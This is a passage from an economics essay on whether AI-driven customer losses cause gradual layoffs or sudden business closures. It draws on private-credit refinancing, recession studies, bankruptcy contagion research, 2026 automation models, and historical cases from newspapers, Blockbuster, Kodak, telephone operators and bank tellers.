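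Some borrowers also add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. *Software Headwinds Drive BDC PIK Yields Higher* (Slok, 2026) links rising yields on such loans to trouble in software. Adding the interest to the debt keeps a company operating but increases the amount it must refinance. At 13% interest, A's debt of 56 would grow to about 71 in two years.

The rating agency KBRA reviewed 495 software and technology borrowers for *Private Credit* and considers high interest rates, energy prices and inflation a bigger near-term risk than AI. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, expects AI to destroy few jobs overall but warns that private credit has lent too much to software companies. His two views are consistent because a company can fail to refinance its debt if lenders believe AI will take its customers, even if it never does.

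A cluster of software restructurings therefore looks likely in 2027 to 2029, and a wave of closures much less likely. Lenders who take over a company like C would keep selling the program, or sell it to a rival, and spend less on developers and sales staff. Many people could lose their jobs quite suddenly this way, even though the companies or products survive. The forecast would be wrong if AI made programs so cheap to replace that revenue fell below even the small cost of keeping one running.

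### Recessions

A recession can lead many losing companies to close at once. Sales fall across the economy, lenders become cautious, and owners who stayed open in the hope of better prices see them fall instead. Managers at healthier companies also find it easier to reorganise work during a recession, because there is less of it to disrupt.

In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, which first appeared in 2012, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu tested whether automation follows this pattern. They used US household survey data to separate routine jobs, such as clerical and assembly work that follows set procedures, from non-routine jobs, and tracked employment per head through each recession. About 88% of the routine jobs lost since the mid-1980s disappeared within 12 months of an official recession. Routine employment recovered after the recessions of the 1970s and early 1980s but not after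 those of 1991, 2001 and 2009.

The 88% figure does not prove that employers automate mainly in recessions. Suppose automation removes 1% of routine jobs every year for ten years. Economic growth adds 1% in each of eight good years, and recessions remove another 4% in each of the other two. Employment stays flat in the good years and drops by 5% in each recession year, so all of the net loss falls in the recessions even though automation continued at the same rate throughout. The loss is just as sudden for workers, but a planner would be wrong to expect automation to stop between recessions.

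Other countries don't fit the pattern well. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, studied 71 recessions across 28 industries and 17 countries from 1970 to 2011. Employment did not recover more slowly after the more recent recessions, and industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots did no worse than others. So technology available to every rich country can't fully explain the jobless recoveries in the United States after 1991.

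*Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn, 2018) compared online job adverts from 2007 with those from 2010 to 2015 in US cities that the 2008 recession hit hard or lightly. The share of adverts that specified a level of education or experience rose by about 5 percentage points more in hard-hit cities than in lightly hit ones, and the share that asked for computer or analytical skills rose by 2 to 3 points more. These differences lasted until at least the end of 2015. Companies that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment, and the change was largest in routine office jobs, which suggests that they were reorganising work around new technology.

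A simpler explanation is that employers ask for more when they have plenty of applicants. Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found evidence of this in job adverts from the same recession, and also found that employers relaxed their requirements as the labour market recovered. This probably explains part of the result, but it doesn't easily explain the gap that remained in 2015 or the link with investment.

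All of this research measures jobs or adverts, and most of the employers in it stayed open. It supports the idea that job losses from AI could come in bursts, but provides little evidence about closures. For closures, the combination of a recession and a refinancing date matters more. A 4% fall in volume would leave Company A with a profit of 0.2 after paying interest at 9%. Refinancing at 13% with no fall in volume would leave it with 0.8. If both happened in the same year, it would lose 2.

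## Whether one company's failure harms or helps its rivals

A recession or a shared refinancing date can bring many companies to the point of closing in the same year. Whether they all close depends partly on whether the first closure harms or helps the others.

One company's failure can help its rivals if its customers move to them, which raises their sales and delays their own failure. It can also hurt them. Suppliers that served the whole industry have fewer companies to share their costs, lenders who lost money on the failed company may charge the others more, and the dismissed staff spend less at local businesses. Some customers may leave the industry altogether rather than depend on a company that could close.

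### Ten agencies and one closure

Suppose an industry consists of ten copies of the indebted Company A. After two years of losing 3 points of volume a year, each sells 94 and loses 1.2 after interest. If one then closes and all its clients move to the other nine, each of the nine gains 10.4 points of volume and makes a profit of 6.1. Their staff would have to handle about 4% more work than at the start, which they probably can. Clients keep leaving the industry at the old rate, but the nine don't lose money again for about two and a half years. If a company closes each time losses reach 1.2 again, the closures come about three years apart, and the industry takes more than 14 years to lose half its companies.

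In this example, the closure also harms the nine surviving agencies. A software supplier that charged the ten agencies 5 each has to recover the same 50 from nine. Lenders add one percentage point to each survivor's interest rate, and lower local spending reduces each survivor's volume by half a per cent. The table compares two cases. In the first, 90% of the closed agency's clients go to its rivals. In the second, only 20% do, and the survivors also lose 3% of their own clients to AI.

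| Effect on each survivor's yearly profit | Clients stay with agencies | Clients give up on agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the closure | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Clients gained from the closed agency | +6.6 | +1.5 |
| Own clients lost to AI | 0 | −2.0 |
| Dearer software | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Higher interest | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Less local spending | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Profit after the closure | 3.9 | −3.2 |

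The clients matter far more than the other items. If the survivors lose 3% of their own clients, the closure helps them only if they win about half of the closed agency's clients. Rivals can easily win that share when a travel agent or a shoe shop closes because of a bad landlord. When an agency closes because AI took its clients, those who remain have just seen AI do the job for somebody else, so they are probably harder to win.

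Even when a company's failure helps its rivals, it does little for the dismissed staff. A surviving rival keeps 70 of every extra 100 in sales only because its existing staff do the extra work. If it hired in proportion to sales, it would keep 8, and its gain would shrink from 6.6 to about 0.8, less than the 1.5 it loses from the other harms.

### What happens to rivals' shares and loans

Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and competitive intra-industry effects of bankruptcy announcements*, measured how the shares of US companies moved when a competitor announced its bankruptcy between 1970 and 1989. On average, a portfolio of competitors lost 1% of its value. The bankrupt companies' own shares fell by an average of 21.7%, according to *Effects of advertising and R&D on spillovers from a rival’s bankruptcy* (2023), which cites the same study. Lang and Stulz found larger losses for competitors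 in heavily indebted industries, and in industries where the shares of the bankrupt and the healthy companies usually moved together. In industries with a few dominant companies and little debt, competitors' shares rose.

In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald found the same split between two industries. After a bankruptcy, surviving airlines' shares gained value, while surviving railroads' shares lost value. Spirit's rivals quickly filled most of its Atlanta seats, which fits the airline result.

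The average loss of 1% is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks. Investors take a bankruptcy as a sign that the industry's customers may be leaving, so rivals' shares fall even if the closure itself brings them business. Many of the bankrupt companies may also have reorganised and kept competing with less debt. The differences between industries are more useful, because they suggest that rivals are most likely to benefit when there are few of them and they owe little. Rivals are therefore less likely to benefit among translation agencies, which are numerous, or among the many software companies that owe a lot after being bought by private-equity funds.

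A rival's bankruptcy can raise a company's borrowing costs, which adds to its bills in a way that a fall in its share price doesn't. *Industry contagion in loan spreads* found that companies paid significantly more for new and renegotiated loans in the two years surrounding a rival's bankruptcy. The increase was largest in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies and smaller in concentrated industries. Lenders may simply be right that the industry has become riskier, but their higher rates still add to borrowers' costs. For software companies with loans due in 2028 and 2029, higher borrowing costs are probably the most dangerous channel, since a few early failures could make refinancing more expensive for the rest.

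A company's failure could also bring down its lenders. Helwege and Zhang (2013), in *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, studied financial companies that failed or nearly failed between 1980 and 2010. They found that one failure did not typically cause a cascade, because most creditors had lent too little to any one company. Even at Lehman Brothers and AIG, the investment bank and the insurer at the centre of the 2008 crisis, most creditors stood to lose no more than 10% of their equity. One reason exposures were small is that regulators make banks spread their lending. Private-credit funds are not banks, and many have lent heavily to software companies, so the finding is only partly reassuring here.

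### The streets around a closed business

Share prices are weak evidence about jobs. *Bankruptcy spillovers* (Bernstein, Colonnelli and colleagues, 2019) measured employment near bankrupt businesses, relying on the random assignment of US bankruptcy cases to judges. Some judges are much more likely than others to turn a reorganisation into a liquidation, so chance partly decides which of two similar companies shuts down. The study covered 91,000 workplaces belonging to 20,000 companies that filed for Chapter 11 between 1992 and 2005. About 40% of the companies were liquidated.

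In the five years after a liquidation, employment at other businesses in the same census block (in a city, usually one block of streets) grew 4.0 percentage points a year more slowly than after a reorganisation (plus or minus about 3.3 points). Where the closed workplace was large relative to its block, the block's other businesses lost nearly two jobs for each job at the closed workplace. Where the other businesses together employed over a hundred times as many people as the closed workplace, the closure made no measurable difference.

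Much of this loss may be jobs that moved a few streets away. Bernstein and colleagues found no effect across the surrounding census tract, an area of up to nine groups of blocks. They roughly calculate that gains elsewhere in the tract offset about 80% of the block's losses, but the underlying estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

The study's results by sector help explain why closures hurt nearby businesses. Shop and restaurant closures hurt other shops and restaurants, presumably because fewer people came to the street. Closures of service companies, such as law firms and advertising agencies, hurt nearby service companies, which the study attributes to a loss of shared knowledge. But factory closures did not hurt nearby shops and restaurants, so the study found no sign that the dismissed workers' lost spending mattered. This is a weak test of lost spending in general, because factory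 workers may live and shop miles away, and a loss spread across a whole city would not show up in one block.

### When layoffs spread the damage

Three models from 2026 depend on this lost spending. In all three, the damage starts when companies replace staff with AI, and no company has to close first.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of $N$ equal companies that sell partly to their own workers. A company that gives a task to AI saves $s$, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but the industry loses $\ell$ in sales because the displaced worker spends less. This loss is split equally, so the company that automated bears only $\ell/N$. Each further task is harder to automate, with the difficulty rising at a rate $k$, so a company stops when the next task would cost more than it saves. Acting alone, it automates a share $(s-\ell/N)/k$ of its tasks. If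 the companies decided together, they would automate a smaller share, $(s-\ell)/k$.

In the paper's illustrative example, the wage is 100 and AI costs 30 per task. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income. Each automated task therefore saves 70 but costs the industry 35 in sales. With ten companies, the one that automates loses only 3.5 of those sales. If $k$ is 100, each company automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for all ten. Promises to hold back would not help, because automating is profitable whatever the rivals do.

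The main version of the model keeps the number of companies fixed, so none can close, and with these values none comes close to closing. Each company earns more than it did before AI by about 1% of its old wage bill, though the gain would have been 6% if all had held back. If displaced workers recover only 20% of their lost income, each company earns less than before AI by about 2% of its old wage bill. For a company with a 5% margin and wages at 60% of sales, that loss would be about a quarter of its profit.

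The result depends heavily on workers spending a large part of their income on the industry that dismisses them. Translators spend almost nothing on translation, and if the share is 1% instead of half, the gap between 66.5% and 35% shrinks to less than one percentage point. The trap therefore can't explain a collapse in one specialised industry, although it might describe a whole economy in which most employers cut staff together. It would also disappear if displaced workers quickly found jobs that paid as well, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The main version assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's product, but this matters less, because each company would still automate about 64% if owners spent half. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task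 equal to the loss it causes rivals, which would be 31.5 here. They accept that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would show up, and suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models a similar loop over time, the one that drives Citrini's fictional crisis. Layoffs cut spending and weaker sales push companies to automate more, while new kinds of work counteract the loop. The paper concludes that the loop runs out of control if AI improves faster than a certain threshold. But the formula in its proof implies the opposite, that the economy is more stable when automation responds more strongly to AI progress, so the threshold deserves little weight.

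In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) reach a different kind of result, in which a company's best choice depends on what the others do. The title refers to an older theory in which factories that open together create customers for one another. In their model, every service company in a town already uses AI. A company can keep its full team to work alongside the AI, which gives clients better service but means a large fixed payroll. Or it can let AI do most of the work and pay by use, which lowers its fixed costs but leaves it less of each dollar of sales. Workers spend much of their pay in the town, while AI fees and, in the simplest version of the model, profits leave it.

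Suppose a full team costs 50 a year. A company that keeps its full team also spends 30% of its sales on AI. A company that automates cuts its payroll to 20 but spends 60% of its sales on AI, because it uses more AI per job and charges less. Clients from outside the town spend 80 a year at each company, and workers spend 60% of their wages on the town's services. The table shows one company's profit.

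| What the other companies do | Sales per company | Profit if it keeps its team | Profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep their teams | 110 | 27.0 | 24.0 |
| All automate | 92 | 14.4 | 16.8 |

Both outcomes are stable because no company gains by automating alone while the others keep their teams, or by rebuilding its team alone after the others have automated, although every company would earn more if they all rebuilt. Keeping the team pays only while sales are above 100, so once more than about 56% of companies have automated, the rest earn more by automating too. If companies reconsider their staffing every two years on average, about 63% of the remaining teams disappear within two years.

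A small improvement in AI can lower the threshold a lot. If automated companies spent 58% of their sales revenue on AI instead of 60%, only about 16% of companies would need to automate before the others followed, and the cascade would continue even if AI stopped improving. A cascade can also start in a trade where AI is the better choice and spread, through lost wages, to trades where it isn't. The threshold is less decisive if companies look ahead, because over a range of starting points they may either automate or rebuild, depending on what they expect the others to do.

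The result would not hold in several cases. If displaced workers replaced half their lost earnings and kept spending them in the town, sales with every company automated would be 101 instead of 92, and rebuilding a team would be profitable again. Falling wages also make teams cheaper to rebuild. If companies differ widely in how much their teams are worth to them, there is no single threshold and they may switch to automation one by one. And if automation earns at least as much from each dollar of sales as a team does, companies automate whatever their neighbours do. Local ownership narrows the problem in the layoff-trap model, but here it can widen the range of conditions for a cascade, because AI fees leave the town whoever owns the companies. The mechanism also needs customers who live on local wages, so it applies better to a town's accountants and design studios than to a translation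 agency with clients in six countries.

A cascade of this kind would be sudden, but it would displace workers within companies that stay open. Banerjee and Wang assume that automated companies can always pay their remaining staff, so none closes. Debt could force companies to close. If each company in the example paid interest of 20 a year, it would earn 7 while all the companies kept their teams and lose 3.2 once all had automated.

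## Past disruptions that ended in sudden failures, and some that did not

Companies lost customers to new technology long before AI, so past cases provide a test of this account. Newspapers, video rental, photographic film, telephone operators and bank tellers are often cited as warnings or as reassurance. The relevant facts in each case are how fast customers left, the companies' costs, margins and debts, and how fast companies and jobs then disappeared.

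### Newspapers and their advertisers

In 2000, US newspapers earned $48.7 billion from advertising and $10.5 billion from readers, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers Fact Sheet* (2023). About 40% of the advertising revenue came from classified ads, the short notices for cars, flats and jobs. Those ads then moved online, where many were free. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Craigslist Et Al Take $13.6 Billion Out Of Classified Ads Sector* puts the industry's classified revenue at $19.6 billion in 2000, $10 billion in 2008 and $6 billion in 2009.

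Most of a newspaper's costs don't depend on how many ads it prints. It needs reporters, a printing press and delivery drivers whether the classified section runs to four pages or twelve. When it loses ads, it saves little more than the cost of newsprint and some sales staff, so its profit falls almost as much as it would from a price cut that lost the same revenue. With costs like these, a simple reading of the break-even formula would predict a collapse within a few years.

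That is not what happened.

| Year | Advertising revenue ($bn) | Revenue from readers ($bn) | Newsroom jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 49.4 | 10.7 | 72,600 |
| 2006 | 49.3 | 10.5 | 74,410 |
| 2009 | 27.6 | 10.1 | 60,770 |
| 2010 | 25.8 | 10.0 | 55,260 |
| 2015 | 20.4 | 10.9 | 44,120 |
| 2020 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 30,820 |

(The revenue figures are Pew's, and the job figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.)

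Newspaper advertising revenue held up until 2006 because growth in other ads covered the early losses in classifieds. It then fell by $17.8 billion between 2007 and 2009, as a recession hit ads for jobs, homes and cars. Those two years account for 45% of the decline from 2005 to 2022, compared with 12% if the decline had been even. Newsroom jobs fell fastest slightly later, from 2008 to 2010. Those two years account for 36% of the jobs lost between 2006 and 2020, compared with 14% if the losses had been even.

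Newspapers survived that burst largely because they started with high margins. Listed US newspaper companies commonly had operating margins of around 20% in the early 2000s. Between 2006 and 2010, the industry's revenue from advertisers and readers fell by 40%. A paper with sales of 100 and costs of 80 then had to cut its costs by 25% to break even. Newsroom jobs fell by 26% in those four years, so if papers cut their other costs by a similar share, they cut just about enough to break even. A paper that started with Company A's margin of 8% would have had to cut 35%.

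Newsroom jobs also fell at roughly the rate that research on sticky costs would predict. They fell by about 0.64% for each 1% fall in revenue, close to the 0.71% that Anderson and colleagues measured for overhead over four years.

Newspapers also earned money from readers. Advertisers left quickly, but readers left slowly and those who stayed paid more, so revenue from readers never fell far below $10 billion and had reached $11.6 billion by 2022. The later figures probably overstate how well local papers did, because since 2013 Pew has estimated them from the accounts of listed companies, which include the New York Times and numbered only four by 2022.

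### Craigslist, city by city

The national figures can't be used to separate the effect of online ads from the effects of the recession or readers' changing habits. The spread of Craigslist, a classified-ad website where most ads were free, offers a better test. It started in San Francisco in 1995 and opened local sites gradually, reaching 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008, so researchers could compare newspapers in cities that already had a site with newspapers in cities that didn't yet.

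Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, also compared newspapers that employed a classified-ads manager, which they treated as dependent on classified ads, with newspapers that did not. They measured how much more the dependent papers changed after Craigslist arrived. According to NYU Stern's summary of the final results, dependent papers cut their classified rates by 20.7%, raised subscription prices by 3.3% and lost 4.4% of their circulation. Their rates for display ads, the larger ads that shops and brands buy, also fell.

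Losses in one part of a newspaper's business spread to others because its revenue from readers and its revenue from advertisers are linked. The paper keeps its subscription price low because each extra reader makes its ads worth more. When classified advertisers leave, an extra reader is worth less to the paper, so it raises the subscription price. Some readers then cancel, and display advertisers pay less because the paper reaches fewer people.

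Seamans and Zhu put this into a small model. Suppose a paper in that model earns 35.3 from classified ads, 47.1 from display ads and 17.6 from subscriptions, and two-thirds of its classified advertisers leave. If it changes nothing, it loses 23.5 of its 100 in revenue. If it raises the subscription price to the most profitable level, which is two-thirds higher, it loses 12% of its readers and still ends up 22.1 worse off. Charging readers more recovers almost nothing, so the paper has to cut costs. (Papers in the real world raised prices far less than this, as the 3.3% shows.)

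The published version of the study, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, estimated that Craigslist saved buyers of classified ads $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. This was roughly $600 million a year, a small part of a classified business worth $19.6 billion in 2000. Websites such as Monster and eBay also took ads, but they started everywhere at once, so this kind of comparison can't measure their effect.

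Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021), in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, tracked staffing at more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010. They first checked that Craigslist had not picked cities where newspapers were already weak. After they controlled for population and the quality of local internet service, the year Craigslist arrived was unrelated to local papers' earlier circulation or staffing.

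After Craigslist arrived, the average newspaper cut about 1.2 of the roughly 21 jobs it listed in an industry yearbook, or 6%. Newspapers with a classified-ads manager cut 14%, and those without one cut hardly any. The cuts grew over the following years and were largest among advertising managers. Newspapers also cut senior editors by about 9%, and cut politics editors more than sport or entertainment editors. The number of pages stayed the same, so the remaining staff had more work.

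The study found no effect on the number of newspapers, even in places where papers had relied most on classified ads. This is some of the best evidence against the premise that companies close instead of shrinking, because the study includes papers that closed as well as those that survived. But the yearbook lists mainly managers and editors, so the 14% may not apply to printers or drivers. The study also covers only dailies and stops in 2010, so it would miss a paper that used up its reserves and closed in 2015. Finally, it measures only the effect of Craigslist, which is smaller than the combined effect of all the websites that took newspapers' ads.

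Djourelova and colleagues disagree with Seamans and Zhu about why readers left. They found no significant rise in subscription prices and attribute the lost circulation to thinner political coverage. If they are right, the staff cuts that kept the papers going for longer also drove away some of their remaining customers, an effect the break-even formula leaves out.

### Where the newspaper jobs went

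The number of US newspapers fell 39% between 2005 and 2025, from 8,891 to 5,428, according to counts by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school cited in an AP report in Business Standard. Newspaper employment fell 75% between 2005 and 2024, from 365,460 jobs to about 91,500, the Courier-Herald reported.

These two figures give a rough idea of how many jobs disappeared because papers closed. If the closed papers had been of average size, their closure would explain about half of the lost jobs. But they were probably much smaller, since all but 24 of the 360 papers that shut between the end of 2019 and May 2022 were weeklies, which usually have few staff. So most of the US newspaper jobs were lost through within-firm displacement, at papers that stayed open, where the average workforce fell from 41 to 17.

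The large dailies that closed were often the weaker of two in the same city. The Rocky Mountain News, for example, closed in February 2009, leaving the Denver Post as Denver's remaining large daily. This fits the idea that a closure can help the surviving competitor when customers have few alternatives.

Debt bankrupted newspaper owners more often than it closed their papers. The investor Sam Zell took over the Tribune Company in 2007, mostly with borrowed money, and the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2008 with about $13 billion of debt. The Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times kept publishing during the bankruptcy because, like the bankrupt oil producers, they were worth more to their lenders open than closed.

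The long decline of newspapers continues, and closures are becoming more frequent. Medill counted 130 closures in one annual report and 136 in the next, which covered the year to autumn 2025, according to Poynter (2025). The pace was about three a week in the 2026 report (*Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report*, Editor & Publisher, 2026). That is close to 3% of the remaining papers a year, compared with an average of about 2.4% since 2005. Newspaper jobs fell by a further 8% in 2025, according to *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*. Many of the owners who gave up in 2025 were independents or small chains that had run papers for decades. Publishers are also losing readers who used to arrive from search engines, which may make the remaining closures happen sooner.

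Newspapers can close suddenly in one region even when the national decline is gradual. In June 2026, Paddock Publications closed more than a dozen Illinois papers at once. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) describes a 130-mile stretch across five southern counties that now has almost no local journalism. A reporter in Anna, Illinois, could not have foreseen that loss from national figures spread over twenty years.

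### Blockbuster and video rental

Video rental came much closer to an industry collapse. Blockbuster, the largest chain, had about 9,000 stores and more than 80,000 employees in 2004. Its revenue fell by a third, from about $6 billion that year to about $4 billion in 2009, as customers moved to Netflix, which then mainly sent discs by post, and to Redbox, which rented them from machines in supermarkets for a dollar a night.

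Neither rival had to pay for stores, while Blockbuster paid for rent and staff in every store however many films it rented out. Its store leases lasted for years but ended at different times. If leases run for ten years and expire evenly, a chain can leave a tenth of its stores each year without paying for empty ones, and some customers of a closed store will drive to the next one. For a while, leases therefore slowed Blockbuster's decline. Bankruptcy let the company reject unwanted leases all at once.

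Blockbuster also had debt unrelated to renting films. Viacom, the media group that owned most of Blockbuster, separated from it in 2004. Before the separation, Blockbuster borrowed to pay its shareholders, including Viacom, a special dividend of about $900 million. At an interest rate of 9%, that adds about $80 million a year to fixed costs, or 1.3% of sales in 2004. A company with a 20% margin could have absorbed this, but Blockbuster lost money in most of the following years, and the added cost was one reason it failed.

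Blockbuster tried to adapt. It stopped charging most late fees in 2005 and built its own postal rental service. Both changes cost money immediately, while it still had to pay for its stores. The adopter in the AI example has the same problem, because its savings arrive a year after prices have fallen.

Blockbuster filed for Chapter 11 in September 2010. It planned to reorganise by giving bondholders ownership in place of most of its debt, but it kept losing money, and the satellite television company Dish Network bought it at auction in 2011. Dish announced in November 2013 that it would close the last 300 or so company-owned stores. Movie Gallery, the second-largest chain, had already liquidated in 2010 and closed more than 2,000 stores. It too had borrowed heavily, to buy Hollywood Video in 2005.

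The two companies that dominated the business failed in the same year, after losing customers to the same rivals and with large debts coming due in weak credit markets. The collapse was less abrupt than the bankruptcy date suggests, because Blockbuster had been closing stores for years before it filed and the last ones stayed open for three years afterward.

It is hard to say how much the debt mattered. Without the 2004 dividend, Blockbuster might have had several more years and perhaps a smaller, profitable business, but it would still have been renting discs when streaming replaced them. The debt probably explains the timing of the company's failure in 2010 but very little of its cause.

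### Kodak and photographic film

Film sales began to fall around 2000 as people bought digital cameras, and in some years that decade the market shrank by a fifth or more. Film had been very profitable for Kodak, the American company that dominated the business, but the profit depended on volume. Its plants coated wide rolls of plastic with many thin layers of light-sensitive chemicals, at high speed and in huge quantities.

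Suppose a coating line sells film worth 100 a year, with fixed costs of 60 and variable costs of 20. Its profit margin is 20%, and a 25% fall in volume eliminates the profit. If the film market shrinks by a fifth each year, the line loses money in the second year. A company with ten such lines can close some and move their work to the others, which keeps the remaining lines busy. It can no longer do this when only one line is left, so large producers with many plants can shrink for longer than small ones before they face the same losses.

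Kodak shrank in this way before it filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. From 2003 until the filing, it closed 13 factories and 130 photo-processing laboratories and cut 47,000 jobs, nearly three-quarters of its workforce, leaving about 17,000. A restructuring programme that ran from 2004 to 2007 cost more than $3 billion, including equipment written off. Kodak also still owed pensions and health care to former employees from its larger days, a fixed cost that it could not reduce by cutting output.

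Kodak's bankruptcy was a reorganisation, and the company came out of it in September 2013 smaller and mainly serving commercial printers. Its largest job cuts had come years before the filing.

Kodak's Japanese rival Fujifilm had similar factories and lost the same customers at the same time. It also cut thousands of film jobs, but it avoided bankruptcy, partly because it used its coating skills to make films for flat screens and built up its medical business. Cost structure alone can't explain why only Kodak went bankrupt.

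### Telephone operators

Telephone operators lost their jobs suddenly even though their employer was in no danger of failing. In 1920 AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators, almost all of them young women, were about half of its workforce. They connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard, until a mechanical switch that let callers dial for themselves replaced most of that work.

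Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles to find when cities switched to dial telephone service, and compared those dates with census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main sample is 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because smaller cities usually switched every subscriber at once. The final step, cutting the wires to the old switchboard, took minutes. Afterwards, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators in the city fell by 50% to 80% and stayed down.

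The country as a whole switched to dial slowly. Dial phones rose from 32% of the AT&T network in 1930 to 60% in 1940, and the last manual exchange, on an island off California, closed in June 1978. The gradual national decline in manual service was therefore made up of hundreds of sudden local ones.

Young women who came of working age after a changeover were as likely to have a job as those elsewhere, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. But new jobs did not make up for the lost ones in cities that depended on manufacturing or that the Depression had hit hard. Women already working as operators did worse. Ten years later, operators in cities that had changed over were less likely to be working than similar operators elsewhere, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Because most women changed their surnames on marriage, Feigenbaum and Gross tracked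 the operators through family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records.

AT&T had two advantages as an employer that a failing company lacks. It needed two or three years to prepare each exchange, so it knew the date well in advance. Its operators also left often, at rates of up to 40% a year. At that rate a workforce falls to 36% of its size in two years if nobody replaces those who leave, so AT&T could in principle have made most of the cut without dismissing anyone. (It still had to run the switchboards until the last night.)

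AT&T could take decades to automate its operators' work because no competitor was using cheaper technology to take its customers. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, argue that two other things slowed it down. Operators' work was tied to billing, equipment, prices and customer service, so all of these had to change together. And the savings were large only in big cities, where the number of possible connections had become unmanageable. They doubt that regulation caused the delay, since the rules rewarded AT&T for investing in equipment.

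Their evidence suggests that automation is slower when one task is tied to many others, which also applies to AI. It doesn't show that a company under competitive pressure could wait 59 years. A translation agency whose processes are hard to reorganise may lose its clients to a new company that never had the old processes.

### Bank tellers

The number of bank tellers rose for decades even though cash machines did the task that tellers spent most time on. The economist James Bessen explains why in *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average number of tellers in a US city branch fell from about 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more, and the number of city branches rose by 43%.

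This is the fixed-cost argument in reverse. The machines reduced the minimum staff a branch needed, so it could break even with fewer customers, and places that had been too small for a branch could now support one. By Bessen's figures, the number of tellers per branch in cities fell from 20 to 13 while the number of branches rose 43%, which left 18.6 tellers for every 20 before. New branches therefore replaced about four-fifths of the lost jobs in cities. The rest of the growth needs other explanations, such as a larger population and the removal in the 1990s of legal limits on banks opening branches in other states.

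Teller jobs peaked at about 600,000 in the late 2000s and had fallen to roughly 350,000 by 2023. People who cite tellers as proof that automation creates jobs usually leave out the years after about 2010. Cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, but mobile banking removed much of the reason to have them, and banks closed branches as customers visited less often.

The later decline in teller jobs took well over a decade and happened inside banks that were mostly profitable. Hundreds of US banks did fail after the 2008 financial crisis, but for reasons that had little to do with technology. Regulators usually arranged for a healthier bank to take over the branches, often within a weekend, so most branches opened as usual on Monday with their tellers working for a new employer.

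### Famous failures are a biased sample

People remember Blockbuster and Kodak because they failed. Few people tell stories about a company that lost a third of its customers, closed some offices and carried on. Suppose new technology disrupts 100 industries and 10 of them collapse. If the public remembers 8 of the 10 collapses and only 9 of the other 90 industries, then almost half of the remembered cases are collapses, although only 10% of the disrupted industries collapsed.

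Looking only at failures also makes it hard to learn what caused them. Blockbuster had leases and debt, but so did many retailers that are still open. To know whether debt matters, a researcher also has to count the indebted companies that survived. The Craigslist studies and Lang and Stulz's work on bankruptcies are useful partly because they start with a whole group of companies, chosen without regard to what happened to them later.

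In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 cases that Clayton Christensen, the business scholar who popularized the idea of disruption, had used to support his theory. Only seven matched all four elements of the theory, one of which is that established companies floundered because of the disruption.

The reassuring cases aren't a random sample either. Writers choose bank tellers because the outcome was surprising, and historians can study telephone operators in detail because one giant company kept good archives. So the five cases here can show how a mechanism works and that an outcome is possible, but not how likely an industry exposed to AI is to collapse.

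### What separates the cases

| Case | How fast customers left | Costs and margins | Debt | Company closures | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US newspapers | Classified ads: down 69% in nine years. Readers: slowly | Mostly fixed costs, margins near 20% | Heavy at some chains | 39% of papers in 20 years, mostly small ones | Down 75% in about 20 years |
| Blockbuster | Revenue down a third in five years | Store rent and staff, thin margins | About $900 million borrowed for a dividend in 2004 | Bankrupt in 2010, last company-owned stores closing from late 2013 | Over 80,000 in 2004, nearly all gone in ten years |
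| Kodak | Film sales down a fifth or more in some years | Plants built for volume, high margins at first | Loans and large pension promises | Reorganised in 2012–13 | Down nearly three-quarters in the eight years before bankruptcy |
| Telephone operators | They stayed | Regulated monopoly | Not a factor | None | Down 50–80% among young women when a city switched, but decades nationally |
| Bank tellers | They stayed, but later visited less | Branch costs fell with cash machines | Not a factor | Few caused by technology | Rose until the late 2000s, then down about 40% |

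The clearest difference is who owned the new technology. AT&T and the banks owned it and kept their customers, so they could choose when to cut jobs. Blockbuster, Kodak and the newspapers lost customers to somebody else's technology and had to cut jobs as fast as their customers left. Owning the technology protected employers much more than it protected workers such as AT&T's operators.

Among the three that lost customers, a high starting margin helped a business last longer. Newspapers started with margins of about 20% and had readers who kept paying, and most were still publishing twenty years later. Blockbuster had a thin margin and few customers who kept paying. Being able to shrink in small steps also helped, since a newspaper can dismiss one editor and Kodak could close one plant of many. Newspapers had high fixed costs and lost customers, yet they took more than a decade to shed most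 of their jobs. This weakens the simple explanation that high fixed costs quickly turn a loss of customers into closure.

Debt had more effect on when companies failed and who owned them afterwards than on whether the work survived. Lenders kept the Tribune papers going because the underlying business was still viable, but they could not do the same for a chain of video shops.

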